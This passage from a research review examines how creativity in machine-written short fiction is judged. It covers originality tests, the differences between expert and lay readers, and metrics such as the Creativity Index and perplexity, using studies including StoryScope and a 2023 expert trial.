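Two lapses rated 3 and 1 in a scene with four speeches give 5 − 2 − 0.3 + 0.6, or 3.3.

The average score was 3.21 for paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the drop comes between flawed but good characters and egoists, so models struggle even with characters who are selfish but not evil. They did worst with deceitful and manipulative characters, and often replaced scheming with open aggression. GLM-4.6 had the best villain score, 2.96, which was below the average for paragons.

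Yi and colleagues attribute this pattern to safety training, which pushes models towards honesty and helpfulness. The pattern fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. Villains made up only 2.6% of the characters in the collection they drew on, so the models' training data may also have contained fewer of them. Playing a part in a scene is a different task from writing a whole story, and the scores didn't come from human readers.

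*StoryScope* is the largest source of evidence on whole stories. It used a language model to infer a writing prompt from each of 10,272 published short stories. Five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then wrote stories from those prompts. One of the five, Gemini 3 Flash, also answered 304 fixed questions about every story, including its own. In a check on 240 answers, its average kappa with two human annotators was 0.84, compared with 0.74 between the annotators.

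The narrative treated the protagonist's choices as morally ambivalent in 59% of the human stories but only 38% of the machine ones. The difference is consistent with the role-play results, though ambivalence is much milder than villainy. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) cautions that *StoryScope*'s questions on perspective don't fully measure either voice or focalization.

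### Emotional range

The experts judged whether a story balances interiority (thoughts, feelings and memories) with exteriority (actions, speech and setting) "in a way that feels emotionally flexible". The explanation also required a broad and realistic spectrum of emotions. A story that moves gracefully between a widow's thoughts and her gardening but never leaves sadness could satisfy the wording of the question without meeting this added requirement. Experts could therefore disagree about whether it passes, which may partly account for the low kappa of 0.32.

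Stories passed when they moved smoothly between characters' inner lives and the outside world. They failed when readers couldn't tell memory or metaphor from present events, when the feelings were abstract and clichéd, or when characters had little inner life.

In *StoryScope*, newer machine stories averaged 3.93 on a five-point scale for how deeply the narration enters characters' minds, compared with 3.67 for human stories. The main difference was in how they conveyed emotion. Bodily sensations and metaphors were the main method in 81% of machine stories and 38% of human ones, while naming the feeling was the main method in 8% of machine stories and 29% of human ones.

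Machine stories also used setting to reflect characters' moods more than human stories did (4.07 against 3.58 on a five-point scale). If rain falls mainly because the heroine is unhappy, the description of the weather serves to describe her feelings. A reader who checks only that a story includes both the outer world and the characters' inner lives would miss this. More machine plots also resolved internally, through understanding or acceptance (47%, compared with 27% of human plots).

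### Plot turns

A plot turn had to be surprising and appropriate. According to the explanation, an unexpected event should still obey the rules of the story's world, and a character shouldn't act inconsistently just to shock the reader. An answer of no can mean that nothing surprising happened or that something absurd did. The experts often complained of random or nonsensical turns and of unusual premises that came to nothing.

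Sui and colleagues found predictable endings in recent machine stories, which suggests that the typical fault may have shifted since 2023 from arbitrary plot turns to expected ones. They also note that none of the 22 criteria in EQ-Bench's creative writing test directly covers tension, so this widely used ranking can miss the problem.

*Echoes in AI* (Xu, Jojic and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models repeat plot ideas. In Kafka's very short story "Give It Up!", a lost man asks a policeman for directions, and the policeman tells him to give it up and turns away. The researchers had GPT-4 continue the story 100 times from the man's question. None of the continuations resembled Kafka's ending. The policeman recommends the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 mention a bakery. Any one of these endings might seem reasonable, and only the full set shows how conventional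 they are.

To score a complete story, Xu and colleagues cut it into short segments and had a model continue the story 20 times from each earlier point. A segment scores high if its plot idea rarely appears in the continuations. They scored 50 amateur stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum and 50 summaries of television episodes, along with stories that GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA-3 wrote from the same openings or prompts. The human stories scored significantly higher.

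A model's continuations will resemble its own stories, which could bias the comparison. To test this, the researchers scored 40 of LLaMA-3's stories against continuations by GPT-4. The scores rose by only 0.6 points for the television plots and 1.6 for the Reddit prompts, compared with a gap of more than 6 between LLaMA-3 and the human writers.

The score also reflects what readers find surprising. Four people rated 159 segments from nine LLaMA-3 stories for surprise, and their average rating had a rank correlation of 0.55 with the score. Each rater's correlation with the other three was lower (0.38 to 0.49). Machine stories were more likely to follow a surprising segment with a predictable one, which Xu and colleagues connect to hasty endings that leave a mystery undeveloped.

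This method scores human writers against a model's predictions, so it can't show whether people repeat one another. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) compared stories directly. It used human stories of 200 to 300 words written for 44 Reddit prompts, and stories that ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, wrote from the same prompts. A judge read one story and chose which of two others had the more similar narrative.

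Two people judged each of 100 sets, choosing which of two stories was closer to a reference story, and agreed on 86%. When one model wrote the reference, they chose another model's story over a person's 91.1% of the time. An automatic method that matched human choices 82% of the time was then applied to a much larger collection. It rated machine stories closer to a human story than to another machine story in only 9.2% to 16.8% of comparisons. Even when the reference was a human story, another person's story was the closer one only 30.8% of the time.

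D K and Hatzel conclude that leading models converge on an average story, which is fairly close to many human stories, but that the models' stories lack the variety found among human ones. The comparison between different models is the most convincing evidence, because the human stories in each pair came from different people, while two stories by one model are like two attempts by one writer. Telling models what to avoid and changing the randomness setting made little difference.

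*Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026) reports much the same for popular Chinese models that continued novels. Their plots tended to have three parts, in which the hero sets out, defeats the enemy and triumphs.

### Originality in theme

For theme, the experts judged whether "an average reader" would get "a unique and original idea" from the story, so they had to guess what a less experienced reader already knew. Even so, theme has the highest kappa of the six tests and the biggest lead over the agreement that averages alone would give. The experts seem to have agreed on which stories had a meaningful idea.

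The four stories in each set shared a plot, so *The New Yorker*'s lead, 75.0% against at most 19.4%, must come mostly from what the writers did with that plot. Some of the lead may reflect craft, since the explanation the experts read describes how a *good* story gives its reader new insight, and their reasons for failing stories included disjointed narratives and vague characters. A story with a fresh idea might therefore have failed because it was badly told.

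One of the writers who proposed the test wanted an original "message", but the experts praised stories that left questions open and avoided a single meaning. The difference matters for machine fiction, which tends to spell out its themes. In *StoryScope*, the narrator comments on the theme in 77% of machine stories and 52% of human ones, and characters use dialogue for philosophical debate in 59% of machine stories and 34% of human ones. A reader looking for a stated message would often reward stories that lack the openness the experts praised.

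### Originality in thought

This is the test for clichés, which the explanation defines as ideas, expressions, characters or plots that have lost their effect through overuse. The experts' comments on four versions of one plot, in which a pregnant woman witnesses a shooting in a synagogue, show how broad that definition is.

The *New Yorker* version won praise for its language, including the run-together "sonhisownflesh" for a rabbi's monotonous drone. In Claude's version, the expert found no overused expressions but hackneyed ideas. GPT-4's version had stereotyped characters and events so arbitrary that they gave it "a vague form of originality". GPT-3.5's used stock phrases, such as reality hitting the heroine "like a tidal wave". The same question covers all these faults in ideas, characters and wording. One expert wondered whether originality in thought could be separated from originality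 in theme.

GPT-4 passed the cliché test 44.4% of the time, the highest pass rate of any model on any of the six tests. It passed the theme test less than half as often. Avoiding clichés is easier than having a new idea, since a writer can do it with plain, careful prose.

Some clichés are noticeable only across several stories. The experts noticed that "inky" skies, "inky darkness" and "tendrils" recurred in the machine stories, but a reader who met "inky darkness" once would probably let it pass. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) counts such repetition, including names, stock metaphors such as "tapestry of emotions" and sentence openings. Bans seem to replace some repetitions with others. Forbidding the name Elara made Hemlock more common, and a general instruction to avoid clichés raised the concentration of repeated sentence openings from 32.5% to 53.8% in one case.

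*LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) paired ten winning stories from a flash-fiction competition with stories that GPT-4o wrote from the same premises. Readers who didn't know where the stories came from found the machine ones more kitschy, meaning roughly that they offered ready-made feeling, even when they liked them better.

Clichés explain only part of trained readers' dislike of machine prose. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared excerpts of up to 450 words that trained writers and models wrote in imitation of award-winning authors. Readers with degrees in creative writing tended to reject the excerpts that a detection program rated most machine-like. Stylistic features, mainly cliché density, accounted for 16.4% of that effect. After ChatGPT was further trained on one author's complete works, the share fell to 1.3%,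 indistinguishable from zero, and these readers preferred the machine's excerpts.

Removing clichés does little to change a story's narrative features, such as plot and chronology. In *StoryScope*, Gemini rewrote 278 of its own stories to remove clichés and overwritten passages. A program that used only narrative features still distinguished them from human stories almost as well as before, scoring 93.9 out of 100 instead of 95.5.

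### Originality in form

The explanation for this test lists many kinds of formal invention, including broken timelines, unusual narrators, stories told through letters or newspaper clippings, mixed genres and odd typography. Chakrabarty and colleagues illustrate them with well-known novels. Alice Walker tells *The Color Purple* through letters. Neil Gaiman's *American Gods* mixes fantasy, mystery and myth. William Faulkner's *The Sound and the Fury* follows the thoughts of several characters, and its opening section jumps between decades without warning.

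*New Yorker* stories passed this test 63.9% of the time, their second-lowest rate on the 14 tests. Machine stories received 4 yes answers out of 108, 3 of them for GPT-4. The experts described the machine stories as linear and conventional, with occasional experiments that added little. The prompt didn't ask for an unusual form, so the result shows what the models did by default in 2023, not the limit of what they could do.

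A form on the list isn't necessarily new. Samuel Richardson published *Pamela*, a novel in letters, in 1740. An expert who only checked whether a story used a listed form would pass a routine story in letters, even though it would be original only compared with most short stories.

The opposite problem affects work that is inventive within strict rules. Chakrabarty and colleagues accept that the test may underrate stories that keep to a traditional structure, such as a myth's. A detective story, for example, can obey every convention of the genre and still have a kind of solution nobody had thought of. This is Boden's second kind of surprise, an idea that fits a familiar style in a way nobody had noticed. Most of the test's explanation is about departures from convention, which are closer to her third kind.

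The explanation also counts following a traditional plot structure "in unexpected ways", so a careful expert could pass the detective story. A less careful one would fail it, but the story could still pass on plot turns, theme and thought, so it would lose one point in 14. Experimental stories face a similar risk on other tests. Kincaid's "Girl", for example, should pass on form but might fail on scene and exposition.

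In *StoryScope*, the gap in form is much smaller than in the 2023 trial. On a five-point scale for jumps in time, human stories averaged 2.40 and machine stories 2.12. For flashbacks and flash-forwards, the averages were 2.58 and 2.31. The difference in subplots was larger, as 79% of machine stories had none, compared with 57% of human stories. A program trained only on the answers about time scored 62.0 out of 100 at separating human from machine stories, the lowest score for any group of questions. A program trained on the answers about characters scored 80.2.

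The two results are compatible because the studies used different kinds of human stories. *StoryScope*'s come from anthologies that include science fiction, horror and adventure, and most tell their events more or less in order. The 2023 trial compared machine-written stories with stories from a magazine that publishes a lot of formally experimental fiction.

### One plot, told conventionally and as an inventory

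An invented example shows how the three originality tests can give different results. It reuses Ana's plot, in which a woman clearing her dead father's house finds a letter from him and phones her brother about it.

The conventional version is told in order, in the third person. In the letter, the father apologises to Ana for hitting her when she was small. He had actually hit her brother, and by the end of his life he had confused the two. Ana has to decide whether she can pass on an apology that belongs to someone else. That idea would be new to most readers, so the story passes on theme. It fails on thought because it relies on clichés: Ana's heart pounds, tears stream down her face and time stands still. Its form is not unusual.

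The other version is written as a house-clearance firm's inventory, with a price and a remark for each object. The letter is listed as "1 envelope, sealed, no resale value, kept by daughter", and the call to the brother appears only as a remark beside the telephone, "in use during visit". The form is unusual and the wording avoids stock phrases, but readers probably already knew its message, that belongings are worth more to a family than to a dealer.

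If the inventory ended with the entry "Father's love: priceless", its form would be unchanged, but the story would no longer pass the test of originality in thought, because that line is a cliché.

| Version | Theme | Thought | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional story | yes | no | no |
| Inventory | no | yes | yes |
| Inventory with the last entry | no | no | yes |

These verdicts are arguable, especially for the first inventory. Its idea is familiar, and since a cliché can be an idea, a strict expert might fail it on thought as well as theme. The story would then lose two points for one weakness because of the overlap that one of the experts noticed.

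### A reader's impression and a count of rarity

Verdicts like these depend on what the reader has already read, unlike Torrance's count of rare answers. Xu and colleagues argue that a machine story may seem novel to someone who has read few others and banal to someone who knows the model's output. The 2023 experts read three machine stories in every set, and by the time they recognised the "inky" skies, they were starting to judge rarity too.

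*StoryScope* applies Torrance's idea to fiction. It uses its narrative questions to measure how far each story is from the 25 stories most like it, and counts the more distant stories as rare. Human stories averaged the 71st percentile for rarity and machine stories the 49th. The human story was the rarest of the six versions for 57.8% of prompts, compared with 16.7% expected by chance.

The comparison group exaggerates this gap. Five out of every six stories in the collection came from a model, so a choice that every human writer made could still look rare. Tom's originality score rose for a similar reason when Maya was his only comparison. Another of the researchers' measures largely avoids this problem by comparing how widely each source's stories spread around their own average. By that measure the gap is real but smaller, with human stories about a fifth more varied than a typical model's.

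A rare story may also be a bad one. Models wrote 41 of the 83 rarest stories in a test set of 8,262. Some of those may be inventive, and others may resemble GPT-4's synagogue story, whose events were hard to predict because they were arbitrary. The expert who read it called it "thoughtless", but a count of unusual features could rank it above a well-made story with a familiar structure.

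## Does the verdict depend on who reads the story?

In the 2023 trial of the TTCW, experts ranked the *New Yorker* story first in 89% of cases. In several later studies, readers without literary training preferred the machine's text. Those studies also used different writers, shorter texts and different questions, so the type of reader may not fully explain the different results.

### Five-sentence stories

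Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, asked 60 people and 60 language models to write a five-sentence story that included certain cue words. According to their automatic measures, the models' stories were stylistically complex but less novel, surprising and diverse than the average person's.

Two graduate students with writing experience, 96 lay raters and three language models also rated the stories for creativity. The students' ratings broadly matched the automatic measures. The lay raters and the language models rated the machine stories as more creative than the human ones.

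Two experts is a very small sample, and a five-sentence story has almost no room for pacing, character or an earned ending. With so little to go on, untrained readers may mistake elaborate wording for creativity. That would be consistent with the models' stylistic complexity, but it is a guess.

### The same passages, two kinds of reader

The 2025 imitation experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues was much larger and also included general readers. In it, the researchers traced part of trained readers' dislike of machine prose to clichés. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from American master's programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 authors, including Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro imitated the same authors. Writers and models received the same instructions, which included 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and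 a detailed account of what the passage should contain.

Readers saw a human passage and a machine passage without labels and chose the better written one. In a separate task, they also saw a passage by the author being imitated and chose the closer imitation. The 28 writers were the trained readers, though they never judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college graduates from the United States and Britain. The two groups made 10,920 choices in total.

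Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which compare the odds that readers chose the machine with the odds that they chose the human. The trained readers' odds ratio for quality was 0.13, which sounds as if they picked the machine about one time in nine. They actually picked it about one time in four. If p is the share of choices that went to the machine, its odds are p ÷ (1 − p), and the human's odds are the same fraction upside down. Dividing one by the other gives:

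odds ratio = (p ÷ (1 − p))²

For an odds ratio of 0.13, p is about 0.27. The table uses this formula for the prompted models and the shares that Chakrabarty and colleagues published for the retrained ones.

| Machine text | Question | Trained readers choosing machine | General readers choosing machine | Kappa, trained | Kappa, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | style | 29% | 51% | 0.58 | 0.10 |
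| Prompted | quality | 27% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Retrained on the author's books | style | 74% | 80% | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Retrained on the author's books | quality | 58% | 70% | 0.67 | 0.12 |

When the machine passages were produced by prompting alone, trained readers clearly preferred the human passages for both style and quality (odds ratios of 0.16 and 0.13). General readers had no significant preference on style (1.06) and favoured the machine passages on quality (1.82). Both groups judged the same pairs, so the texts can't explain why their preferences differed.

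### After training on an author's books

Chakrabarty and colleagues then made 30 versions of GPT-4o, each trained further on the complete works of one living author. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe the content of each, and trained that author's version to write the passage from the description. They left the passages the human writers had been asked to emulate out of the training data.

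Trained readers now preferred the machine's writing, overwhelmingly for style and modestly for quality. General readers preferred it by a wider margin on both. A program that detects machine writing flagged 3% of these passages, compared with 97% of the prompted ones.

The comparison was no longer equal. On average, the retrained models had received 583 times as much text as a prompt contained, while the human writers still had their 20 samples. The result also depends on only 30 machine passages, each of which the researchers compared with three human versions. Even so, it shows that the trained readers had not disliked everything a model writes, only qualities that further training could remove.

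The trained readers' kappa of 0.67 for quality is some of the best evidence that experts can agree about particular texts. In the 2023 trial, the large gap between *The New Yorker* and the machines could account for nearly all the agreement. Here the two sources were nearly level. If every trained reader had picked the machine 58% of the time regardless of the pair, two of them would have agreed on 51% of pairs, but a kappa of 0.67 means they agreed on about 84%.

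The headline figure also depends on how researchers combine votes. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a companion paper, reports that experts preferred the human writing to the prompted models' in 82.7% of cases, not 73%. It counts one verdict per pair, decided by a majority of three readers. If three readers each choose the human passage 73% of the time, independently of one another, the majority will choose it about 82% of the time.

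### What the readers were looking for

Both groups had to explain their choices. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, lay readers tended to praise passages that were clear, well organised or easy to follow, and called them "moving" or "powerful" without saying what made them so. Trained readers wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words against 79 for lay readers. They discussed the narrator's point of view, a character's motives and how an image conveyed the theme.

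One lay reader complained about the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for very long sentences. The complaint is a reasonable basis for judging which passage is more pleasant to read, but it is irrelevant to which one uses Wallace's style well.

Trained readers often noticed the same things. For example, two of them separately criticised the same passage in an imitation of Annie Ernaux for explaining too much. The readers were less sure of their standards after learning which passages came from a machine. One of the 21 writers interviewed worried that they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and had chosen an easier passage over a more distinctive one.

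*The Reader is the Metric* finds a similar division in five collections of judgements by 101 readers. It builds a separate statistical model of each reader's choices from 17 measurable features of the texts, such as sentence length and changes in mood. The readers fall into two groups. One group, which includes most lay readers, bases its choices more on readability and on the richness of the sentences and vocabulary. Theme, sentence rhythm and changes of feeling matter more to the other group, which includes most experts.

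The share of comparisons in which readers favoured the machine ranged from 57.6% among business students to 2.2% among the experts of the 2023 trial. This range exaggerates the effect of expertise, because the students read film synopses by ordinary writers and a small language model, while the experts read machine stories alongside fiction from *The New Yorker*. Each set of comparisons paired one kind of reader with one kind of text, so the critics' apparent preference may partly reflect the stories they were given.

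### Very short stories

The TTCW was not designed for short passages or untrained readers. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that its questions suit edited stories of roughly 1,000 words or more, and that several of them concern material a very short story doesn't contain. A 200-word story can be excellent with one scene, one viewpoint and no subplot.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (Aleman Manzanarez, de la Cruz Arana and colleagues, 2025) presents a separate questionnaire for microfiction, defined as complete stories of at most 300 words. It has 15 questions, ten of them scored from 1 to 5, and draws partly on how publishers assess manuscripts. Five literature professors used it to evaluate six human-written stories in Spanish, two each by an established author, a writer published in magazines and a beginner.

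The researchers measured consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when the scores in a set rise and fall together. Alpha was 0.80 and 0.79 for the established author's stories and between 0.13 and 0.75 for the other four. The researchers conclude that the experts judged the work of more experienced authors more coherently.

The evidence for a steady trend is poor. The paper is inconsistent about who wrote two of the stories. In its discussion, the magazine writer's stories scored 0.75 and 0.67 and the beginner's 0.34 and 0.13. In its list of authors, the magazine writer's scored 0.34 and 0.67 and the beginner's 0.75 and 0.13, which leaves little difference between the two writers.

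A high alpha also doesn't mean that the professors gave a story similar marks. Their marks varied most for the established author's stories, with a standard deviation of 1.3 to 1.4 points, and least for the two stories with the lowest alpha, at 0.9. Experience didn't guarantee a better mark either, as one of the beginner's stories averaged 2.9, almost the same as the established author's 3.0 and 3.1.

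A different panel, 16 members of a reading club, read the machine-written stories and gave slightly higher marks overall to three by ChatGPT-3.5 than to three by a smaller model trained on microfiction. The professors in the first experiment read only human stories, so comparing their marks with the club's can't establish whether experts and enthusiasts judge stories differently.

None of these studies had the same readers judge long and short versions of the same stories. Length may well affect the verdict, since machine stories in the 2023 trial did worst on subtext and form, which a 450-word passage tests less. But the studies of short passages also used newer models and different readers, so nobody can yet say how much of the change comes from length.

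### What the readers were asked

| Study | Length | Question | Experts or trained readers preferred | Other readers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 trial of the TTCW | 1,000 to 2,400 words | 14 tests of creativity | human | not asked |
| Ismayilzada and colleagues | five sentences | creativity | human | machine |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), prompted models | up to 450 words | quality of writing | human | machine |
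| Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), retrained models | up to 450 words | quality of writing | machine | machine |
| *LLMs Generate Kitsch* | flash fiction | enjoyment | not asked | machine |

Only the first two studies in the table asked about creativity. The writers and models in the 2025 experiment received the content of each passage in advance, which left them little chance to invent a plot or an idea, so its results are about skill and style. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, readers chose the story they enjoyed more, and 67% of preferences went to the machine's story. A New York Times quiz from March 2026, which Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, also compared preferences. More than 86,000 people took part, and 54% preferred the machine-written text.

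Lay readers don't always favour machine stories, even when asked about creativity. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) found that readers rated human and machine stories about equally.

There is little evidence on how experts judge the newest models. The trained readers in the table judged models from 2023 and 2024. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers preferred GPT-5's stories to GPT-4o's 60% to 63% of the time, a modest lead for a much newer model. They preferred stories by DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, to those by its predecessor V3 only 43% of the time, though this difference from an even split could be due to chance. These figures compare models only with one another, and the readers judged psychological depth and overall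 preference, not creativity.

Surge AI has compared recent models using professional writers' judgements. It reports that EQ-Bench, which uses a model judge, agreed with expert writers as little as 43% of the time. Surge AI sells human-labelled data, so it has a commercial interest in showing that human judges are necessary. We also can't tell from this figure whether those writers would rank the best current model-written stories above published fiction.

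### Noise, taste or an unclear question

Two readers may disagree about a story because one or both judged carelessly, because they want different things from fiction, or because they understood the question differently. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, does little to distinguish these causes.

Repeating the test would help to separate differences in taste from guessing. Suppose Priya and Jonas each choose the more creative story in 50 pairs, and do it again a month later. If each repeats 45 of their own choices but they agree with each other on only 25, their tastes are consistent but different. If each repeats only about 27, they are close to guessing. If asking "Which story surprised you more?" instead raises their agreement from 25 pairs to 40, the word "creative" probably caused much of their disagreement.

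The closest experiment to such a test is in *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* (Sathya, Huang and Cheng, 2026). Each of 115 people read one story by Gemini 3 Pro, rated its creativity from 1 to 7, answered 11 detailed questions, and then rated its creativity again. The average rating rose by 0.30 for stories in a clinical tone and fell by 0.21 for melancholic ones. These shifts are small, and each tone had only about 29 readers. The wording of the second rating question may also have influenced the answers, because it asked whether readers "still" considered the story creative. The experiment does raise the possibility that a long questionnaire such as the TTCW changes readers' overall opinion.

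Sathya and colleagues also found that readers disagreed most about stories with middling averages. They take a score of about 4.5 as a sign that readers were divided, not that the story was mediocre. The pattern is partly a result of the scale, because a story can average close to 7 only if nearly everyone rates it highly. Still, it is a good reason to publish the spread of ratings along with the average.

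There is good evidence that taste accounts for some of the disagreement. The general readers in the 2025 experiment had a kappa of only 0.08 on the prompted models' quality, yet as a group they reliably leaned towards the machine. A lean like this produces almost no measurable agreement, so the low kappa is compatible with a real group preference. It gives no sign, however, that the readers agreed about which passages were good. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) cites an argument by Amidei and colleagues (2019) that low agreement need not mean unreliable data, because people interpret language differently.

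Other results suggest that creativity is harder to judge consistently than overall quality. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers scored 30 Korean essays by students and language models, and agreed more about the total scores than about the two creativity criteria. The five professors of literature agreed strongly on whether a microfiction had more than its literal meaning (0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement), but hardly at all on whether it used language in a new way (0.16). The highest agreement among trained readers, the kappa of 0.67, came from an experiment that did not use the word "creative".

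Consensual assessment, which relies on experts and treats their agreement as the measure, may still give a verdict that depends on who reads the story. Trained readers agreed with one another far more than general readers did, but all 28 lived in the United States and nearly all had attended similar writing programmes, so they may have learned the same preferences. Their agreement shows that they share a standard, but not that it is better than a general reader's or that critics from another literary tradition would apply it.

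Researchers should test a story on readers like the ones they want to learn about, whether those are literary editors or the public, because combining the two groups hides how each one judged it. In the 2025 experiment, 3 trained readers and 19 general readers judged each pair when the models were only prompted. Pooling their choices on quality would give the machine about 53% of the votes, although trained readers chose it only 27% of the time.

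## Can originality be computed from a text or a set of texts?

Trained readers are slow and expensive, and different kinds of readers judge texts differently. A formula gives the same text the same score every time, and a computer can apply it to thousands of stories. Researchers have proposed several formulas, each of which treats originality as something a program can count, such as runs of words that appear nowhere on the web or words that a language model failed to predict.

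### The Creativity Index

Torrance scored an idea as original if few other people had thought of it. *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024) applies the same principle to wording by comparing a text with writing on the web. Its Creativity Index measures how much of the text cannot be pieced together from snippets already online.

Given a length L, a word counts as unique if it doesn't belong to any run of L or more consecutive words that also appears in the corpus, a large collection of web pages.

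uniqueness at L = unique words ÷ all words

Creativity Index = sum of uniqueness over a range of values of L

Suppose a story contains this 20-word sentence: "Tears streamed down her face as she read her father's apology for a slap that had landed on her brother." Suppose the first eight words appear together in the corpus and no other run of five or more words does. Let L, the minimum length of a match, range from 5 to 12. When L is between 5 and 8, the eight-word run counts as a match, so 12 of the 20 words are unique and uniqueness is 0.6. When L is between 9 and 12, the run is too short to count, so uniqueness is 1.0. The total over the eight values of L is 4 × 0.6 + 4 × 1.0, or 6.4 out of a possible 8.

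Suppose the writer rewords the cliché as "Salt water crossed both cheeks while Ana read her father's apology for a slap that had landed on her brother." The image is the same, but the sentence gets the highest originality score if none of its five-word sequences appear online.

| Opening of the sentence | Uniqueness, L = 5 to 8 | Uniqueness, L = 9 to 12 | Index, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tears streamed down her face as she read" | 0.6 | 1.0 | 6.4 |
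| "Salt water crossed both cheeks while Ana read", exact matches only | 1.0 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| "Salt water crossed both cheeks while Ana read", near matches too | 0.6 | 1.0 | 6.4 |

The last row uses a second version of the index, which also counts close paraphrases. A program measures how far the words of one snippet would have to move in meaning to become the words of another, and treats a short distance as a match. If it counts the salt water as a paraphrase of the tears, the score returns to 6.4. The index can miss short clichés even when they aren't paraphrased. The phrase "like a tidal wave", which an expert criticised in one of GPT-3.5's stories in 2023, has only four words, so it counts against a story only if the words around it match too.

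Neither version's score reflects the best thing in the sentence, an apology addressed to the wrong child. The last twelve words would get the same score if they described an apology for a late birthday card in equally rare wording.

Checking every run of five or more words against the web would take a long time, because a 20-word sentence contains 136 of them and the number grows with the square of the length. If an eight-word run appears in the corpus, every shorter run inside it does too, so the program Lu, Sclar and colleagues use looks only for the longest match from each starting word. This takes at most two lookups per word, or 40 for the 20-word sentence.

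They used the index to compare professional writing with text by GPT-3, ChatGPT and three open models, all now long outdated. Each model continued a novel, poem or speech from a human writer's opening sentence. They then searched for matches to the texts in 900 million web documents. With exact matching, the human texts scored 52% higher than the models' in novels, 31% higher in poems and 115% higher in speeches. Counting near matches widened the gap in novels to 102.5%. Instructions such as "be bold and creative" made no significant difference to ChatGPT's score.

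Training on human preferences lowered the models' scores by an average of 30% when only exact matches counted, but by only 9% when near matches counted too. Lu, Sclar and colleagues suspect that models learn a style people like, which makes their phrasing more standard than their content.

The result depends on the corpus, much as Tom's originality score depended on who else took the test. A famous novel would score zero because its full text is online, so the researchers removed every document that copied or quoted the work they were scoring. With those documents removed, classic literature scored 22% higher than popular young adult fiction and 14% higher than books published in 2023. The researchers suggest that complex themes and rich language explain the difference. The age of the prose may also explain some of it, since web pages contain relatively little Victorian English.

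GPT-4 posed the opposite problem, because it had trained on text newer than the corpus, and phrases from that newer text would look original. The researchers had three newer open models write a replacement corpus. Against that corpus, human novels scored 30% higher than GPT-4's. This shows that GPT-4's phrasing resembles other models' phrasing more than human phrasing does, but not how much of GPT-4's phrasing was already on the web.

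### Perplexity, distinct words and grammatical templates

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If each word in a four-word phrase has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If the last word's probability drops to 0.01, the perplexity rises to about 5.3. When perplexity is used to measure originality, less predictable texts score as more original. A misprint therefore raises the score as much as a brilliant image does if the model gives them the same probability.

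A simpler approach is to divide the number of distinct words by the total number of words. The sentence about Ana's tears uses "her" three times and every other word once, so it has 18 distinct words out of 20, a ratio of 0.90. The salt-water version scores 0.95. The ratio falls as a text gets longer because common words repeat, so researchers often split the text into windows of equal length and average the ratios. This makes long and short stories comparable, but the score still ignores word order within each window, so Ana's sentence would still score 0.90 if someone shuffled its words into nonsense.

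Grammatical templates, a method that Chantal Shaib and colleagues published in 2024, detect repeated sentence patterns instead of repeated words. A program labels each word with its part of speech and searches a set of texts for recurring sequences of labels. In machine-written film synopses, one eight-label sequence repeatedly matched versions of the same sentence, in which somebody's life or journey "takes a turn when" something happens. By this measure, a text is more original if it contains fewer common sequences.

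### Where the formulas disagree

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, tested three of these formulas and a model judge on texts whose creativity they thought they already knew. They collected a creative set and an uncreative set in each of three domains:

- The film synopses came from the study by Tian and colleagues. The 150 by people counted as creative and the 150 by language models as uncreative.
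- The practical problems called for everyday objects. The creative solutions used the objects in unusual ways, and the uncreative ones used them normally.
- The research papers were 1,026 submissions to a 2024 machine-learning conference. The 513 that reviewers accepted counted as creative and the 513 they rejected as uncreative, with the two groups matched for soundness and presentation. The formulas scored only the introductions.

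Each cell in the table gives the creative set first. The Creativity Index here uses exact matches and is an average over run lengths 5 to 7, so it lies between 0 and 1. A lower share of texts with a common template suggests more originality.

| Domain | Creativity Index | Perplexity | Texts with a common template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film synopses | 0.72 / 0.53 | 7.03 / 7.36 | 77.3% / 96.7% |
| Practical problems | 0.76 / 0.75 | 13.98 / 14.11 | 38.7% / 31.9% |
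| Research introductions | 0.71 / 0.71 | 8.62 / 8.50 | 54.6% / 63.2% |

Perplexity never separates the sets, because the differences between them are tiny compared with the spread within each set, which is about 4 points for the synopses. For synopses, perplexity slightly favours the machine texts, while the Creativity Index clearly favours the human ones. Templates favour the creative set for synopses and research papers but the uncreative set for practical problems.

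The failure on practical problems is the easiest to explain. The researchers had rewritten all the solutions in a similar style, so the two sets differed in their ideas but hardly at all in their wording, which is all the formula looks at. For example, "prop the window open with a shoe" uses phrases as ordinary as "prop the window open with a wedge". For research papers, the labels may be part of the problem, since a committee can reject an original paper for other reasons.

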